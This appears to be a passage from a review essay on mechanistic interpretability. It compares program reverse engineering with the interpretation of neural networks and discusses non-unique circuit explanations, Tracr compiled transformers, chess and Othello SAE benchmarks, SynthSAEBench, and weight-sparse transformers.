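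Unlike F2Asm's basis, a sparse dictionary that meets the conditions has no equally good alternatives, but its directions may still look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe a dictionary learned from image patches compressed using a random table of numbers. Its columns looked like noise, although the strengths were correct. The familiar edge-like patterns appeared only after the researchers compared those strengths with the original images.

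### Many explanations can pass an exact test

Each byte of a reassembled program can be checked for an exact match with the original, but a feature basis nearly always leaves some error, and somebody has to decide whether the missing part matters. Even a perfect match may not show how a network works, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated with networks small enough to search exhaustively.

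Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking for "only the first" and "only the second" and outputting 1 if either is true. The researchers tried two common strategies for finding out which method a network uses.

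In the first, they listed the parts of the network that could work as networks on their own, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for every consistent way to read the neurons in each part as logic gates, and found an average of 536 ways per part, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy was to start from two algorithms for XOR and search for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Testing a match meant changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the outputs. In total, 159 matches passed every test, including matches for both algorithms.

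Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

These networks are an extreme case. Apart from noise, XOR has only four different inputs, so many wrong explanations can pass the test. A language model receives much more varied inputs, which should rule out more wrong explanations. Consistent with this, training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

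Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Either of Xie and Su's two descriptions of the sine instruction was good enough for predicting results, and Méloux and colleagues accept that any of several explanations may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But Xie and Su had tried every input, whereas two explanations of a language model that agree on all the tested prompts may still disagree on an untested one.

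### Networks with known answers

Several groups have tried to supply the missing answers by studying networks or data they already understand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer. This restores both the designed format and the labels. For example, one program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled network, one layer marks each x with a 1, and a later layer averages these marks. The compiler gives each variable its own direction and records which one.

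Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues also compressed some of them into fewer dimensions. They trained only the table that does the compression, aiming to keep each layer's output the same. The letter-counting network went from 14 dimensions to six without getting worse at its task. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single value instead of using a separate direction for every position, so the compiler's labels were no longer correct.

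This happened even though training could change very little, so starting from a designed network doesn't guarantee that the trained one will keep the design. Researchers can still use the uncompressed networks to catch bad methods, and Conmy and colleagues have tested an automatic circuit finder on them. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar". A method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on a compiled network is only weak evidence that the method works on ordinary networks.

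Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used networks trained on board games, where the facts about a position are clear. One network had learned to predict moves from 16 million chess games and another from 20 million Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that one can read the position of the pieces from the networks' activations. The researchers could therefore list properties in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3", and check whether an SAE had a feature for each.

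The coverage score is the F-measure of the feature that best detects each property, averaged over all the properties. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from all the features that are reliable signs of some property.

| Method | Coverage, chess | Coverage, Othello | Reconstruction, chess | Reconstruction, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
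| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Unlike automated descriptions, these scores clearly separate trained networks from untrained ones. The SAEs contained most of the information about the board, but often not as one feature per piece and square. A feature for a common arrangement of several pieces would help with reconstruction but score poorly on coverage. The probes did much better because they were trained with the right answers.

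By these scores, SAEs with 8,192 features also covered more properties than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on the older tests, the network's loss and the number of active features. The leftover error evidently didn't measure how much of the board an SAE had missed.

But the known answers describe the game, not the network. If an SAE has no feature for "knight on f3", it may have missed one of the network's features, or the network may represent the board with different features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects their own ideas about chess. They also consider designing similar tests for ordinary language a major unsolved problem, because a conversation has no equivalent of a board position to check features against.

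Artificial activations avoid this ambiguity because the researcher chooses the true features. Earlier tests were often tiny, some with fewer than ten independent features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made them behave more like real concepts. About two-thirds belonged to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" could be active only if "animal" was, and some features tended to occur together.

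None of the five kinds of SAE they tested was perfect. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time, each time choosing the direction that best fits what remains of the activation. They reconstructed activations well by exploiting accidental overlap between directions, but did not learn the true directions. Matryoshka SAEs, which have to produce a rough reconstruction from their first few features alone, reconstructed activations less well but matched the true features best. These two kinds show a similar pattern on real language models in SAEBench, which is some evidence that the results on artificial data carry over.

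Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still present their benchmark as a one-sided test. It assumes that features are directions and that activations are sparse sums of them. An SAE that fails when these assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a real network, but a perfect score wouldn't show that real networks satisfy them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the same artificial features to check whether three common SAE scores rise when an SAE gets closer to recovering those features.

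### Training a network to be easier to read

When Pettersen and Morrison couldn't find the calls in cURL, they recompiled it with settings that suited their method. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did something similar with neural networks. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

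For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as possible while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall loss. One of these circuits determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. The network can still do the task when every other node is fixed at its average value, but its performance collapses when only these 12 are fixed.

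Another circuit led to the prediction that the network would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the network averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, one gives 0.1, and the network treats anything above 0.15 as a nested list. In a text of 20 tokens, two brackets give only 0.1, so the network treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues found this mistake when they gave the complete network long lists, and ordinary networks of similar ability made it too.

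This is better evidence than a good reconstruction score, because the explanation could have been wrong about cases that weren't used to find it. It is also the best sign that something learned from a sparse network may apply to an ordinary one. But the two kinds of network could make the same mistake through different mechanisms. Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

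Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. To study existing networks, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with small bridges that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse network's quotation-mark signal from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect, and they describe both as preliminary.

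*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of ordinary networks.

### Do networks reuse a few rules?

Transformers reuse the same weights at every position in a text by design. Experiments are needed to show whether the features they learn are equally general, and some are. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found a chess feature that detects an immediate threat from a rook anywhere on the board, so a researcher who understands it in one game can expect it to mean the same in another.

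The connections between features may be less regular. Four components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. They consider it plausible that sparse and ordinary transformers of different sizes share the same basic circuits. Their evidence so far is that both kinds predict largely the same tokens well or badly, but this could also be true of two networks that work quite differently.

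### Three methods that might transfer

**Changing one thing at a time.** Researchers have varied single parts of networks for years. Hsieh and colleagues varied one operand of an instruction and kept the rest fixed. Similarly, Gao and colleagues freeze or replace single nodes, and Méloux and colleagues swap intermediate values. The method works less cleanly on networks than on most instruction sets. If features overlap, as the three directions in a plane do, adding one also changes the readings of the others. An experiment can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such changes may activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that their method still let them predict and control the network, which was its purpose.

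**Refusing what the examples don't determine.** F2Asm rejects an instruction if its input isn't a combination of inputs it has seen. The same rule would be useless for a typical SAE, because it has so many more directions than the activations have dimensions that some combination of them will almost certainly produce any activation. An SAE could instead refuse activations that it can't rebuild closely enough from, say, 50 features, but somebody would have to choose the number of features and how close is close enough. The SAE studies described here don't report such a rule. When Karvonen and colleagues rebuild a chessboard and no reliable feature for a piece is active, their method marks the piece as absent. Méloux and colleagues come closer to a refusal, since they allow an explanation to leave some ranges of a neuron's activation without a meaning, and other researchers may have gone further.

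**Treating contradictions as missing distinctions.** When two instructions with the same parsed text had different bits, Gai looked for a difference missing from the text. For a network, a contradiction would be two inputs with the same active features but different behaviour. Feature strengths are seldom exactly equal, so exact contradictions would be rare, and a researcher would have to decide how similar two inputs must be for their features to count as the same.

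In the board-game research, people made something like this repair by hand. Li and colleagues had used a nonlinear classifier to read the Othello board from the network's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later did it with a linear classifier, after finding that the network represents pieces as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Under the old labels, the same black disc went with different activations on different turns. Taking into account whose turn it was made the pattern simple. It is unclear from these studies whether anyone has automated the search for such missing distinctions in networks. F2Asm doesn't fully automate it. Its update stops if a new example contradicts one of its shared maps, and Gai leaves splitting the map automatically to future work.

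### The dispute over the precedent

Olah's comparison between a network and a compiled program implies that patient reverse engineering could eventually make a network readable. Supporters can point to the bracket circuit, where an explanation of the mechanism correctly predicted a failure. A company that builds a network can also train another one that is easier to study, whereas Hayes and colleagues couldn't ask NVIDIA for a simpler instruction set.

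Other researchers think the whole programme is a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott call it a "misguided quest" in the title of a May 2025 commentary, which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites. Chughtai and Bushnaq made a narrower criticism in their 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Bushnaq also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Batson and others, so some of the doubts come from people who work in the field.

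libLISA and *InstrSem* succeeded by looking for simple formulas, which suits instructions that engineers designed to be useful and predictable. This is a strong objection to using them as a precedent for neural networks, because training rewards a network for good predictions, whether or not its method is simple. Gao and colleagues write that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Méloux and colleagues say that some questions about a network's mechanism are computationally very hard, and that the evidence may never be enough to identify a single answer.

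These objections are much stronger against a complete account of a large model than against a partial one. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse network only on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. NVLift similarly covers only 47 instructions instead of the whole instruction set. But NVLift can identify an unsupported instruction by its name. A researcher who has explained how a model refuses requests in one set of prompts has no comparable way to tell when a new prompt makes the model use a different mechanism.
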